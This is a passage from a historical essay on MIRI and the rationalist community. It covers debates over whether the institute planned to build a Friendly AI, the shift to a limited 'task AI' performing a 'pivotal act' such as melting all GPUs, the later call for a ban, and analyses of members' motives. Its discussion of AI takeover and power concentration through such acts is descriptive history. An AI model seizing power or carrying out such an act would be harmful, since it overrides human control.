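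The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can delay superintelligence for long. Byrnes thought building it would require new ideas more than computing power, which would make a ban very hard to enforce. So far, the most capable systems have needed vast data centres, which governments can find. If that continues, the alternative Dai wanted is more realistic than Byrnes thought, though someone might still discover a method that needs far less computing power.

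Byrnes also argued against intelligence augmentation. He wrote that existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than Friendly AI, and that more geniuses would speed up both and bring the same disaster sooner. He saw little connection between raw intelligence and good judgement about AI. This is a serious problem for Dai's view that smarter people would recognise the danger, although the behaviour of today's researchers can't show what people much smarter than anyone alive would do.

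### Whether the institute meant to do it itself

Dai originally wrote that MIRI planned to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Habryka objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years, and had understood their strategy to be making technical progress on alignment, building up a public field of research and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He couldn't rule out that they had also meant to build the AI themselves, but he didn't think it likely, and he objected to people treating it as common knowledge. Dai changed the phrase to "world-altering".

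Other commenters cited evidence from before Habryka's time. One linked to *Creating Friendly AI* and an SL4 message, both from 2001, and another to the talk with the line "'Someone' is us". Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, found that Muehlhauser had written in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI in particular creating Friendly AI, "or at least, a functional equivalent". Dai found it interesting that something everyone on LessWrong had known twelve years earlier now took research to establish.

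Muehlhauser's essay also shows that the leaders disagreed. When he and Yudkowsky rewrote the institute's mission statement in early 2013, their compromise was to do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human AI with humane and stable goals. Muehlhauser hoped building one would never be necessary. In a conversation with Karnofsky and others later that year, Yudkowsky said the work didn't have to happen in MIRI's basement. But he had never had much hope of handing a set of results to some unknown AI project thirty years later. He wanted a project that took the danger seriously from the start.

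For the years up to 2013, the institute's own statements support Dai. It intended to build a Friendly AI, or to be at the centre of a project that did. Habryka remembers a later period, when the plan had changed. Dai replied that he was mostly discussing the earlier period, and that people at MIRI may have had different intentions. He thought Yudkowsky was the keenest on building something himself and also had the most influence.

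### From a sovereign AI to a limited task

In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky lowered his aim. He had wanted the first powerful AI to run the future according to humanity's considered wishes, but he decided that its builders would have to get far too much right at the first attempt. He now favoured a task AI, built to do one limited job for its operators. The job had to be a "pivotal act", big enough to end the immediate danger from other AIs so that people could work out the rest in safety. Dai dated the change to 2014 or 2015, while Eli Tyre, another member of the community, thought it was around 2016. MIRI described the new approach publicly in a strategy update of November 2017.

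Years earlier, a LessWrong member had proposed a similar idea in *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*. The member suggested a "shield AI" that would keep the world roughly as it was until the institute got its full design to work. The shield AI would hunt down and destroy any AI that was growing too powerful too quickly, and strict limits would stop it from seizing too much of any resource.

According to Taylor, people at MIRI discussed pivotal acts such as melting all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told that it had to be "much bigger than that to fix the game board". Habryka saw a huge difference between trying to take over the world and advising people who would build a superintelligence anyway to use it for a pivotal act. Taylor replied that she was less sure what MIRI itself meant to do, but that the plan clearly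 involved a massive concentration of power.

MIRI's own article on task AI admitted that a sovereign AI would tempt its builders mainly during development, whereas a task AI would go on tempting its operators for as long as they used it. Switching to a task AI therefore somewhat weakened Dai's objection about untested philosophy but strengthened his objection about power. Dai also doubted that a suitable task existed. If an AI melted every GPU, he wrote, people would start building new ones the next day. He knew that melting GPUs was only an example and that Yudkowsky was keeping the real task secret, but he thought the real task had similar problems.

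One commenter, who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, still thought building a task AI might sometimes be right. He wrote that nobody should build a superintelligence, but if somebody was about to do so anyway, and a team had a repeatedly checked design and a decent way of governing its use, he might tell the team to go ahead. Dai asked what a decent process would look like for a project that depended on speed and secrecy, and whether anyone had ever written one down.

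MIRI no longer wants anyone to try to build a Friendly AI, and now campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligence. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, another supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good intentions make no difference when nobody understands how to control the result, because an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". Habryka described the ban as a pivotal act in itself, perhaps to be followed by a programme of intelligence augmentation, which is close to what Dai proposed in 2011.

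## Explanations of the motive: belief, religion, status and fear

Wei Dai suspected Yudkowsky of looking for a quest, but there are other explanations of the community's motives. Some members say they simply believed the argument about AI and acted on it, while journalists and scholars have compared the group to a religion. Dai later attributed much of the motivation to status, and Richard Ngo attributed much of it to fear. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person, and different members probably had different reasons.

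### Belief

People who think something will probably kill everyone have an obvious reason to try to stop it. Davis defended this simple explanation in his email to Metz. He wrote that many readers took the essays as "a literal description of reality", as literal as the fact that there is an apple on the table when you see one there. To them, AI was the same kind of danger as asteroid strikes and global warming. He did not think they were mainly looking for comfort or wanting to feel they were working on something mythic.

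When they met that October, Metz asked Vassar what the group had been trying to do in 2008. Vassar pointed to a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and said everybody's goal had always been to get people to look at a few short arguments and check whether anyone could make them rigorous. He also rejected Metz's suggestion that studying rationality had led people to worry about AI, saying they had been thinking about AI first. That is true of the SL4 veterans, but not of Mike Blume, who came for the essays on self-deception.

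Metz then said that a brick might fall on his head when he left the house, but he still went out. He asked what the chance was that AI would kill him that day. Jessica Taylor made a rough estimate. If superintelligence arrives on a random day in the next hundred years, the chance that it arrives on any given day is about 1 in 36,500. That is then multiplied by the chance that it kills him. If the chance that it kills him is one half, the result is 1 in 73,000. The average American's chance of dying on the road on a given day is about 1 in 3 million.

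Metz objected that bricks exist and this AI might not. Vassar answered that the particular brick that was going to hit him might not exist either. Taylor had spread the probability of superintelligence arriving evenly over a century, which was unrealistic, as she said herself, since few people expected it that afternoon. But the exchange supports Davis's description of how members think, because Taylor and Vassar compared the risk of being killed by AI with the risk of dying in other ways.

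Belief also explains why Yudkowsky reversed his plans once he decided that a superintelligence would be dangerous by default, but it explains less well why he kept the same goal. He chose his life's work before he had examined the argument, and he kept to it every time he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do.

Many other people accepted the argument and did very little. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), James Hughes, who ran the think tank IEET, found it puzzling that so few had done more than give a couple of dollars to Friendly AI research. He also wondered why nobody had attacked AI laboratories, and suggested that these men hadn't grown up with guns, saw the computer as their tool and rarely lived near anyone who agreed with them. He overlooked Benton House, where people who agreed had lived together. Yudkowsky's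 rules against doing harm for a good cause may also help explain the lack of attacks.

Vassar insisted that every ten-year-old understands the danger. If he was right, something besides understanding must explain why only a few dozen people rearranged their lives around it.

### Religion

Metz thought religion was part of the explanation. In The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), he called Lighthaven a temple. Lighthaven is a former hotel in Berkeley that the organisation behind LessWrong now runs as a conference centre. One of its buildings is named after Bayes and has stained-glass windows, and people meet at the centre every Tuesday evening to discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study". Each December, hundreds of members celebrate the winter solstice with songs and with speeches about the fate of the world. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and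 theologian, told him, "Religion is text and story and ritual," and she thought all three were present.

Davis accepted some of this, agreeing that a group debating what its central text means is behaving like a religious one. At seventeen he had written in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were a lot like religious stories of salvation, only more plausible. Metz complained, with some justification, that members often make the comparison themselves but get upset when he prints it.

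But his evidence is from the wrong period to explain the founders' motives. The owners bought the hotel around 2022, and the solstice celebrations also came after LessWrong was established. Rituals may help to keep people committed, but these began too late to explain why anyone started an institute in 2000. *Building a machine God* (2026) reproduces part of a later article by Metz, in which the founder of an AI start-up describes a generation of scientists who grew up with books like Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and shunned traditional religion in favour of technology. Dawkins published that book in 2006, so the description could apply to later recruits but not to the people on SL4.

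Scholars of religion have mostly compared ideas, which avoids the problem of dates. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books about robots and AI. Their writers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies to live in it. Yudkowsky's first essays, with their hope of ending death, fit this fairly well, and people around him expected to move their minds into computers.

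The comparison with apocalyptic religion fits Yudkowsky less well after 2003. It is usually made about Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined a paradise that Thelot (2026) describes in *The AI Apocalypse*. Yudkowsky had come to expect death by default. He also refused to say how likely humanity was to survive, whereas in most apocalyptic prophecy the faithful know how the story ends.

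Hughes called the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect" of transhumanism, meaning that they expected a sudden and total transformation of the world. Most of them thought it would come whatever people did. He classed Yudkowsky's institute as the "messianic" version, because its members believed that a few programmers could decide between catastrophe and paradise. Hughes was not neutral, since he belonged to transhumanism's left wing, which by his own account had lost control of the World Transhumanist Association to libertarians and Singularitarians in 2009.

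He also quoted a list of differences between the Singularity and the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. He presumed that a Singularitarian had added it to Wikipedia. Some of the differences are real. Yudkowsky did think the outcome was uncertain and depended on what people did. Others have held up less well:

- The list claimed that there were no religious trappings, but members now gather for the solstice.
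- It claimed that nobody expected revenge on non-believers, but Roko had described something close to that in 2010.
- It claimed that insiders had no special privilege, but Hughes thought most Singularitarians expected to be among the lucky people who would merge with the machines.

The anthropologist Beth Singler used the thought experiment Roko's basilisk as her main evidence. In her paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which she announced in 2016 in *Don't read this post*, she traced it to older religious arguments such as Pascal's wager. She called the expectation of a superintelligence with its own intentions "implicit religion", a term for secular beliefs and habits that work like religious ones. She opened her summary with the notice that banned the subject on LessWrong and its claim that Roko's post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

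The resemblance to Pascal's wager is clear, but a person who literally believed that a future machine might punish him would also be frightened, so the fear fits the explanation from belief as well as the one from religion. The fear also occurred in only one episode, and most of what members wrote about AI contained no threat of punishment.

In another version of the comparison, the philosopher Émile Torres argued in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that those who dread superintelligence and those who want it sooner share one futuristic faith and are caught in a "clash of eschatologies", or stories about the end of the world. This would explain how Yudkowsky could move from one side to the other and keep so much of his outlook. But the explanation rules out very little, because it fits both hope and dread, and both haste and delay.

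Taillandier (2021) read transhumanist futures as a continuation of postwar liberal politics rather than as religion. Her paper, *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, borrows the title of Yudkowsky's first essay. She identified three ideas of what drives history in these futures: the freedom of individuals to remake themselves, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the adding up of individual interests over the long term. Bostrom's sum of future lives is a clear example of the third.

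Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism*, added that both liberal and socialist transhumanists have been vanguardists, who give a scientific or economic elite the job of working out humanity's priorities. The British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal already thought this way in the 1920s. This vanguardism explains better than a hope of salvation why a dozen people without any mandate felt entitled to prepare a decision for everyone. But studies of published ideas can't show why some readers moved to Santa Clara and others did not.

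The members' own religious views don't settle the matter either. In a 2007 survey that Hughes reported, about two-thirds of the World Transhumanist Association called themselves atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, and over nine in ten expected progress to come from human effort and not from God. LessWrong's users were even more secular. But if the cause replaced a lost faith, it would be expected to attract atheists. An unusually high number of former believers would support this explanation. Yudkowsky, Blume and multifoliaterose had all lost a faith, but so have many other American atheists, and three cases are too few for a comparison.

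### What moved them and whether they were right

Much of the quarrel between Davis and Metz was about whether the belief in AI's danger rested on faith, rather than about motive. In a conversation on 12 August 2025, which Davis published as *My Interview with Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, he asked why Metz had written of members' "near-religious concerns" about AI rather than just "concerns". Metz said that nobody knew how to get from existing systems to one that could destroy humanity, and that believing it would happen was a leap of faith. Davis replied that an uncertain argument about probabilities is not the same as a leap of faith.

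Davis also brought up Geoffrey Hinton, who had put the danger above 50 per cent and clearly hadn't got the idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Metz answered that many of Hinton's students disagreed with him. Their disagreement is relevant to whether Hinton is right but doesn't explain where his worry came from. Hinton's case shows that someone can reach the conclusion without joining the group, but not that people inside the group reached it the same way.

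One reader of the interview said the word "religious" was part of the problem. Many rationalists use it to mean that a belief has no evidence, while many newspaper readers are religious and don't take the word as an insult.

Taylor tried to show where the comparison fails by using Mormonism, which also has teachings about space and the transformation of human beings. In her view, Mormons don't expect to win academic debates about these teachings, whereas rationalists offer arguments meant to convince someone who takes nothing on faith. This is a good reason to examine the arguments, but it doesn't show that they are correct or that they were what motivated people.

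Davis distinguished more clearly than anyone else in these conversations between the community's motives and whether its fears were justified. He told Metz that the community had turned into a "doomsday cult" and also that "doomsday is still real". These statements are compatible because people's motives don't determine whether they are right. A doctor who wants fame above all may still find a cure. In 1997 Yudkowsky sincerely believed he had proved that one should build a superintelligence, but his proof was wrong.

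Motives do matter to people who can't check the argument and have to rely on those who have. Such a person might start out giving the danger a 10 per cent chance of being real, and assume that people who judge only by the evidence would endorse the claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. One endorsement from someone who judges that way should raise the estimate to about 31 per cent. If there is an even chance that the endorser would have endorsed the claim whatever the evidence, for the sake of friends or glory, the estimate should rise only to about 14 per cent. If the endorser was certain to endorse it whatever the evidence, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

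You never end up below 10. Discovering a bad motive can cancel someone's testimony, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary.

### Status

In a 2025 discussion with Ngo on LessWrong, Wei Dai described the community as a place where people compete for respect. He thought every group does this, but that groups differ in what they reward. On LessWrong, he said, users gained respect by reasoning carefully and by catching others who hadn't. He counted his own complaints about Yudkowsky's overconfidence as part of this competition, and admitted that it must look as absurd from outside as any other small group's contest for prestige.

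Ngo asked how much careful thinking could be worth if LessWrong's leading figure had not been careful about his own main subject. Dai answered that Yudkowsky was also playing a second game, which rewards people for saving the world or for being seen to try. Dai didn't think Yudkowsky cared more about status than he himself did, only that they had competed for different prizes. This would explain why Dai, who accepted much of the same argument, spent his time on problems he found interesting.

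Someone who wants to be a hero would probably prefer plans that give him the leading part, even when a duller plan would do more good. The institute's history partly supports this. It chose to build a Friendly AI when Dai had suggested publicising the danger, and it told a volunteer who offered to help run the institute that he was too good for such work. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent a summer at Lighthaven, told The New York Times, "We want to work on something mythic," and compared the attraction to that of the Manhattan Project.

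But for most of the 2000s, the cause brought little respect from anyone outside the group. Roko's friends thought he was weird. Dai could reply, correctly, that people care most about the opinion of their own circle, but then doing almost anything one's friends admire would count as evidence of status-seeking. Yudkowsky also had no such circle when he made up his mind while reading a library book.

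Gleiberman, an anthropologist who studies effective altruism, looks at more tangible rewards. In a working paper, she describes talk of apocalypse as part of a strategy for shaping policy and research agendas. That is plausible for the later period, when rich donors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the field, but it is a poor explanation of why people earlier warned one another about AI on a small mailing list.

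### Fear

Ngo thought Dai's explanation was incomplete, because if Yudkowsky wanted to be a hero, it still didn't explain why he wanted it so badly. Ngo thought that extremely strong wishes to change the world usually come from deep emotional disturbance, above all from fear. He applied this to Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and thought all three should have had a less intense desire to found an AI laboratory.

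He had developed the idea in a series of twelve posts that began with *From fear to excitement* (2023). There he argued that fear drives much of ordinary behaviour, well beyond obvious cases like stage fright. In the introduction to the series, *Replacing fear*, he called fear the most fundamental negative emotion holding him back, and probably many other people. He believed most people could learn to act much more out of excitement.

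Ngo saw this explanation as compatible with Dai's. People may have evolved to seek status because it helped them survive and have children, but some feeling had to drive them to seek it, and he thought that feeling was fear. So he and Dai disagreed mainly about the remedy. Dai doubted that people could learn to care less about status, since the only example he found in the series was Ngo himself. He also worried about what would happen if they did, because concern for reputation helps keep people moral.

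Fear is hard to separate from belief, because anyone who thinks his family will probably be killed has good reason to be frightened. Ngo's explanation is right only if the distress came before the belief or is out of proportion to the danger the person believes in. Blume fits this explanation, since he was depressed and lonely before he moved into Benton House. Roko's misery, however, seems to have come largely from trying to live up to the cause. Kaj Sotala has written that he felt both hope and anxiety.

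Yudkowsky himself is a difficult example of fear as a motive. His warnings about nanotechnology show that he was afraid of something, but his early essays are exuberant, and in messages from 1998 he could contemplate the end of humanity calmly.

Taylor's explanation combines several of these motives. She told Davis and Metz that around 2016 and 2017, people around her talked of altering their own minds to carry out a "special mission to save the world". One of two senior colleagues, she wasn't sure which, told her that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally. She thought such people had been looking for something important to do and had found that few causes stood up to scrutiny. On this view, they already wanted a mission, and the argument led them to choose this one.

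### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

These explanations overlap so much that members' own accounts of their motives are seldom enough to choose between them. They differ more in how they predict members will behave when circumstances change.

| What changes | If the motive was belief | If it was religion | If it was status | If it was fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone refutes the argument | Drops the plan | Reinterprets the argument and stays | Does whatever the group now admires | Finds another danger |
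| A better team takes over the work | Helps that team | Stays for the community | Resents losing the leading part | Can't trust the other team |
| The member breaks with the group | Still thinks the danger is real | Loses interest | Takes up what new friends admire | Remains anxious |
| The member becomes happier | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on | Eases off without changing beliefs |

Yudkowsky did drop his first plan, though slowly. His reluctance to leave the work to another project could be explained by a desire for status or by fear, but also by belief, if he had good reason to think the other projects were careless. MIRI later campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, which is hard to explain if its leaders mainly wanted to build it themselves, although trying to stop everyone from building it can be heroic too.

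Davis and Taylor are useful cases because both have become sharp critics of the community. Davis thinks its leaders deserve criticism and no longer defers to Yudkowsky, but he still believes the basic case for AI risk, which he told Metz he could check himself. One would expect this if the argument had convinced him. Blume's case is partly evidence against this explanation, because the cause took up less of his life once he was happier, though he never dropped it entirely.

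The best evidence of motive would be what people wrote before they joined, since those who explain themselves years later know how things turned out. Yudkowsky's messages from the 1990s and Davis's teenage diary are valuable for this reason. Most members left no such record, so the only evidence for them is what they remember.

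## How members later compared their choices

Kaj Sotala wrote about the appeal of transhumanism in 2009, while he was still involved in it, and again about fifteen years later, when he no longer called himself a transhumanist. In the earlier account, he described a cycle of excitement, disillusionment and reorientation that he had seen among transhumanists online.

The excitement starts when someone first comes across ideas like superintelligent AI or radically longer lives. The newcomer joins mailing lists and the local transhumanist association, reads for hundreds of hours and tries to spread the word. This usually lasts several years. Disillusionment follows when the newcomer notices that the discussion isn't bringing the technology any closer, and that the same people keep arguing about whether a copy of your mind would be you. Sotala began to wonder why the outlook needed a name at all,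 since nobody calls themselves a "cellphonist" for using a mobile phone.

In the last phase, some people drop transhumanism because the label attracts too much hype. Others, including Sotala in 2009, decide that the cause needs different work, such as reaching a wider public or training for research, and leave the lists because they are busy. He added that some have realised how much work this would be and stopped trying. He still thought the early enthusiasm was useful because it could keep people working for the cause long after they left the lists.

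### Sotala leaves AI strategy

Sotala followed his own advice and spent several years on AI strategy research, the study of how AI might develop and what people should do about it. He didn't enjoy it much or feel very good at it. Thinking all day about how AI might destroy everything he cared about also depressed him. He eventually decided to stop until he felt better, and the decision itself made him feel better.

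In 2009 he had treated working for the cause as the stage when people grow up. His later career looks more like a repeat of the same cycle, with research in place of the mailing lists.

Looking back, he thought some of his anxiety and depression had nothing to do with AI. He had held them off by telling himself that AI would one day solve all problems, including his own. Therapy and attention to his actual circumstances worked better. By then he also thought AI was more likely to lead to a bad future than a good one, so looking forward to it was no longer much comfort.

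Sotala gave up the work even though he still called AI clearly the most important thing in the near future. This partly supports Richard Ngo's view that fear drove people in the community. But belief could produce the same behaviour, since someone who is convinced that a problem matters but finds that he is bad at working on it has good reason to leave it to others.

One reader thought the story fit a less healthy pattern they had noticed, in which someone tries to work on AI alignment, fails, and gives up. Giving up is often the right decision, the reader said, but the person then rearranges their other beliefs to feel better about it and announces the new outlook in a way that encourages others to follow. When Sotala asked what he was supposed to be rationalising, the reader mentioned that he had abandoned transhumanism as a goal and no longer pinned his hopes on AI.

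Sotala answered that he used labels to describe what he was and did. He called himself Finnish because he had Finnish citizenship, had always lived in Finland and spoke the language. He was glad that museums existed, but he only visited them occasionally, so he didn't call himself a museum person. He still thought many transhumanist ideals were good, but calling himself a transhumanist while no longer doing anything for them would have felt more like rationalisation to him.

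Sotala's answer is persuasive about the label. The change in his beliefs about AI also weakens the charge, because he had become gloomier, and someone looking for an excuse to stop would more naturally decide that the danger was small. The reader did say that he might have misread the post.

The charge applies more strongly to another of Sotala's changes of mind. Fear of death had once been a large part of his motivation. After reading philosophy, he came to think that there is probably no lasting self, so that in some sense he dies and is reborn all the time, and he became less afraid of dying of old age. That conclusion may be true, but it is also convenient for someone who fears death.

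Other readers tested how far Sotala believed it. He imagined being copied and then drawing lots with the copy to decide which of them would face a firing squad. He expected to be terrified if he lost, even though an identical copy would walk free. So the philosophy had made him less afraid of dying in fifty years, but not of dying next week.

Another reader told Sotala about a scene in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*. A boy who can expect to outlive the stars is afraid that he will turn into someone else, and his father explains that each day he can choose, honestly, how new experiences should change him. Sotala replied that he now felt more desire to live for several hundred years so he could do that.

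### Porter's unpaid decades

Mitchell Porter, the Australian who was on SL4 in its early days, never gave up transhumanism. A few months before he turned 55, he looked back on a life spent on it since his teens in the late 1980s. He still wanted to reverse ageing and thought people could become something more than human. But he had also wanted to help bring this about, and he felt he was mostly still starting from scratch.

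For years he lived in shared houses, as a graduate student might, and did as little paid work as he could to leave time for his real interests. The only successes he considered lasting were unpaid projects on the internet.

He had tried to find backing for larger plans. Around 2007 he wanted to write a doctoral thesis on Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on people's considered wishes. He planned to study it in a cellular automaton, a simple grid world like Conway's Game of Life, where one can specify exactly what a mind is made of and how its values form. No one would support the project because it was too close to science fiction. He also hoped to build a national movement for longer lives, but he says better-placed opportunists shut him out and then wasted the chance.

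Porter blamed both himself and society. He had no relatives in universities or the professions who could have shown him how a career works. He had also come of age on an internet where people gave their work away, and he thought a more careerist outlook would have left him with more options. Society didn't want what he was offering, because there was no mass demand for much longer lives and someone would have had to create it.

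He also admitted that with enough persistence he could probably have earned the doctorate or started the movement. He gave up after the first setbacks because neither was the meaning of his life. They were things somebody should have been doing but nobody was, and when his attempts failed he went back to the private work he cared about more.

That is an unusual confession in a community that had learned from Yudkowsky to look for neglected problems. One more person may do the most good on a neglected problem, but may not still want to work on it after ten refusals. Porter's proposed doctorate was a reasonable idea, though nobody can know whether he would have found anything. Alignment researchers now study how trained systems come to have their goals, and his proposal was an early attempt at a related question in a setting simple enough to analyse.

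Porter also mourned that people's projects would no longer depend on human effort in the way his had, because he expected AI to soon surpass people at every kind of mental work. AI can already advise him, teach him and write with him, which has made some of his old plans easier. He compared AIs to hitchhikers who may take the wheel and then crash the car, throw people out or drive them somewhere unexpected, and he was working toward the last of these outcomes.

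For some people, the loss goes back to childhood. A commenter on *Requiem for a transhuman timeline*, a LessWrong post on a similar theme, remembered asking at age five whether everyone dies. The commenter's mother answered that people would fix ageing in time, and that if they didn't, "we'll just bring you back, because we love you." The parents were arranging cryonics for the whole family and owned books by Drexler and by Robert Ettinger, who had popularized cryonics. Unlike Porter or Sotala, the commenter never had to be persuaded to hope for this future, and called it the closest thing the family had to a religion.

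### Dai expected abler people to come

Wei Dai began his memoir, *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), by praising Yudkowsky for trying to make himself replaceable. He then tried to work out what had made his own ideas good, in the hope that others could learn it.

As a first-year computer science student, Dai read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* and started to worry that AI would one day take over. He assumed that plenty of cleverer, harder-working people would deal with the problem, and he took no courses in AI. He went into cryptography, where he thought he could help indirectly by making computer networks harder to break into.

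Dai had some reason to be modest. He spent three months struggling to learn the number field sieve, a fast method of factoring very large numbers, then met another intern who had learned it in the same amount of time and was already presenting an improvement on the best existing version. Dai puts himself at about the 99th percentile in intelligence, perhaps higher, and describes himself as lazy.

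But the abler people were slow to arrive. Dai lists five things he is proud of:

- In 1995 he released Crypto++, a free library of encryption software, partly because of his fears about AI.
- In 1998 he described b-money.
- He proposed updateless decision theory, a new account of rational choice.
- He argued early for delaying AI because making it safe would be so hard.
- He argued that unsolved problems in philosophy might prevent people from making AI safe at all.

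He says he first argued for delay in an SL4 message in October 2004, and that he was the first person to do so on these grounds. The message fell some way short of proposing a pause, which he did not clearly argue for until 2011.

Dai considered several explanations for this record, including luck and the possibility that he is living in a game or simulation, but settled on two habits. Cryptography had taught him to doubt himself, because people quickly find the flaws in a bad scheme and the flaws are hard to deny once pointed out. He had also stayed away from universities and research institutes, so no employer rewarded him for holding particular views.

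Luck is hard to rule out. Suppose that ten thousand thoughtful people each took up five unusual ideas in the 1990s, and each idea had a one in five chance of becoming respectable later. About three of those people would see all five succeed by chance alone, and each would wonder what was special about his mind. If the chance was only one in ten, probably nobody would see all five succeed. Ideas can also become popular without being right, and Dai's fifth idea hasn't won general agreement yet.

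His trading is the one part of his record that other people scored. Shortly before the stock market fell in the COVID crash, he put a tenth of his wealth into options that would pay if it fell. The bet doubled his wealth, so the options must have risen to about eleven times what he paid. He then traded full time for two or three years, and over about five years his wealth grew eightfold, helped by the general rise in the market. The bet suggests good judgement about at least one emergency that many investors had missed, though it was a single very large success.

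### The price of self-doubt

One of Dai's own stories shows that self-doubt can also delay a good idea. It is about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3 | You get 0 |
| You defect | You get 5 | You get 1 |

Defecting gets you more whatever the other player does, so textbooks recommend it. But if the other player is an exact copy of you and reasons exactly as you do, you will both make the same choice. You will then get 3 each if you cooperate or 1 each if you defect, so cooperating looks better.

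Dai had come to this subject from a puzzle about how to assign probabilities when there may be many copies of you. Under his early theory, a player would cooperate with its copy. He thought this was a mistake, because the accepted view was that a rational player defects, so he complicated the theory until the player defected. Only Hal Finney seriously tried to understand the theory.

Years later Yudkowsky hinted that cooperating could be rational. Dai dropped the complications, combined his old idea with others from LessWrong, and arrived at the updateless theory. In this theory an agent picks the best overall policy for responding to whatever it might learn and then follows it, rather than choosing afresh each time it learns something.

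According to Dai, Yudkowsky had a related theory and was withholding it to test who was good enough to work on Friendly AI. The institute's staff had tried to guess it but had not come close by the time Dai posted his version. In this case, Dai's distrust of himself had made him defer to the textbooks, and he needed a hint from the much more confident Yudkowsky to return to his original idea.

The same distrust had kept Dai out of AI as a student, and it still affects others. One reader of his memoir, who had scored around the 80th percentile on the American law school entrance test, found LessWrong's users intimidating. The reader had applied to AI safety organisations without success and often wondered whether funding would do more good if it went to someone more talented. The reader may be right about funding, but Dai assumed something similar at college, and he was wrong about how soon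 the more talented people would come.

Another reader thought Dai's ideas tended to be correct but impractical, and pointed out that less philosophical people had far more money and influence and were using both to build AI. Dai disagreed about the money, because income from a software product had allowed him to retire in his late twenties. He agreed about influence, since people had largely ignored him for up to a decade or two on each subject.

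Dai's explanation of his success also weakens the case for his old plan to make humans more intelligent before building powerful AI. If he succeeded because he was free from overconfidence and institutional pressure, then breeding people with higher IQs will not give them the same freedom. He noticed this and wrote that genetic enhancement might not be enough. A reader who works on genetic engineering shared this concern and suggested that three out of four gifted children might see the danger, while the fourth goes to work at an AI company because the work is more exciting.

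In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote with regret that he had argued against some of Yudkowsky's assumptions from early on, but perhaps not hard enough, because he benefited from them. Yudkowsky had made decision theory central to AI safety, and Dai already had ideas about decision theory. The community valued those ideas, and he enjoyed belonging to it.

Dai is more critical of others, and thinks early AI safety researchers should have said much more plainly that the problem might be impossible to solve in time without a long pause. Some of them now support a pause but haven't publicly examined their earlier view, and Dai holds them partly responsible if newcomers repeat the mistake. One commenter rejected this account of what went wrong. The commenter had believed since the early 1990s that no pause long enough to be useful would ever happen, and thought many others had too. On this view,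 these people had considered a pause and judged it hopeless, which may have been a mistake, but a different one from overlooking it.

Dai's doubts now extend to humanity as a whole. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), he argued that humans "aren't safe" as builders or overseers of powerful AI, and that more time to think would not be enough to fix this. He remains a private person. He discussed his career that summer in Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, but listeners heard an AI voice reading an edited transcript.

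### Yudkowsky's two changes of mission

Yudkowsky says he has sharply changed his institute's public mission twice. In 2001, he realised that someone might need to work on making AI safe, and he told the institute's main financial supporter, who had been paying for a project to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. In the early 2020s, he announced that the technical work on alignment would not be finished in time and that the institute would mostly warn the world instead. He added that, judging by experience, he would probably keep his job if he had to change course again.

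Yudkowsky deserves credit for both changes. It is hard to tell your main donor that you no longer believe in what he is paying for, and few founders do it even once. But the first change was less sharp than it sounds, since in April 2001 Yudkowsky still thought a superintelligence would probably be ethical. By his own account, he saw the full danger in his 1997 proposals in late 2002. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the end of the process in 2003.

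The institute's own summary simplifies the history further. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as research on building superhuman AI "without catastrophic outcomes". This omits the first year or so, when the founders wanted to build such an AI quickly and expected it to be good. Elsewhere MIRI has said its goal has always been to make the long-term future go well. That is true, but broad enough to cover both racing to build a superintelligence and campaigning to ban it.

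Yudkowsky knew that people can enjoy confessing to a terrible mistake. He once persuaded a would-be AI builder that safety mattered, and the man cried out that he had almost destroyed the world and had been a villain. Such a confession is flattering because it implies that the person was close to building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this a trap and wrote that he had known better than to fall into it.

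Yudkowsky preferred to ask how his mistakes had come about. *Rationality Reading Group*, a LessWrong series, summarizes in one line his essay about his skill at defeating other people's ideas. He had won so many arguments that he assumed his own ideas must be right. Dai's training in cryptography was nearly the reverse, because other people attacked his schemes and he learned to look for the flaws before they did. A clever teenager on a mailing list can always find someone weaker to beat, and nothing forces him to test his own plan the way a cryptographer has to.

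According to the same summaries, Yudkowsky also thought that some of the mistakes he made while he was besotted with intelligence later became very useful. He may be right, but people who have built a career on an early obsession are likely to see their mistakes that way.

When Yudkowsky collected the Sequences in a book in 2015, he wrote that he had done many things completely wrong, and that he was fine with this because otherwise he would have learned nothing since. He thought his largest mistake was assuming that readers mainly needed the theory of rationality, when the hard part was finding ways to practise it. The next largest was writing about big, impressive problems instead of everyday life, where people could have practised. He hoped the Center for Applied Rationality would fix this.

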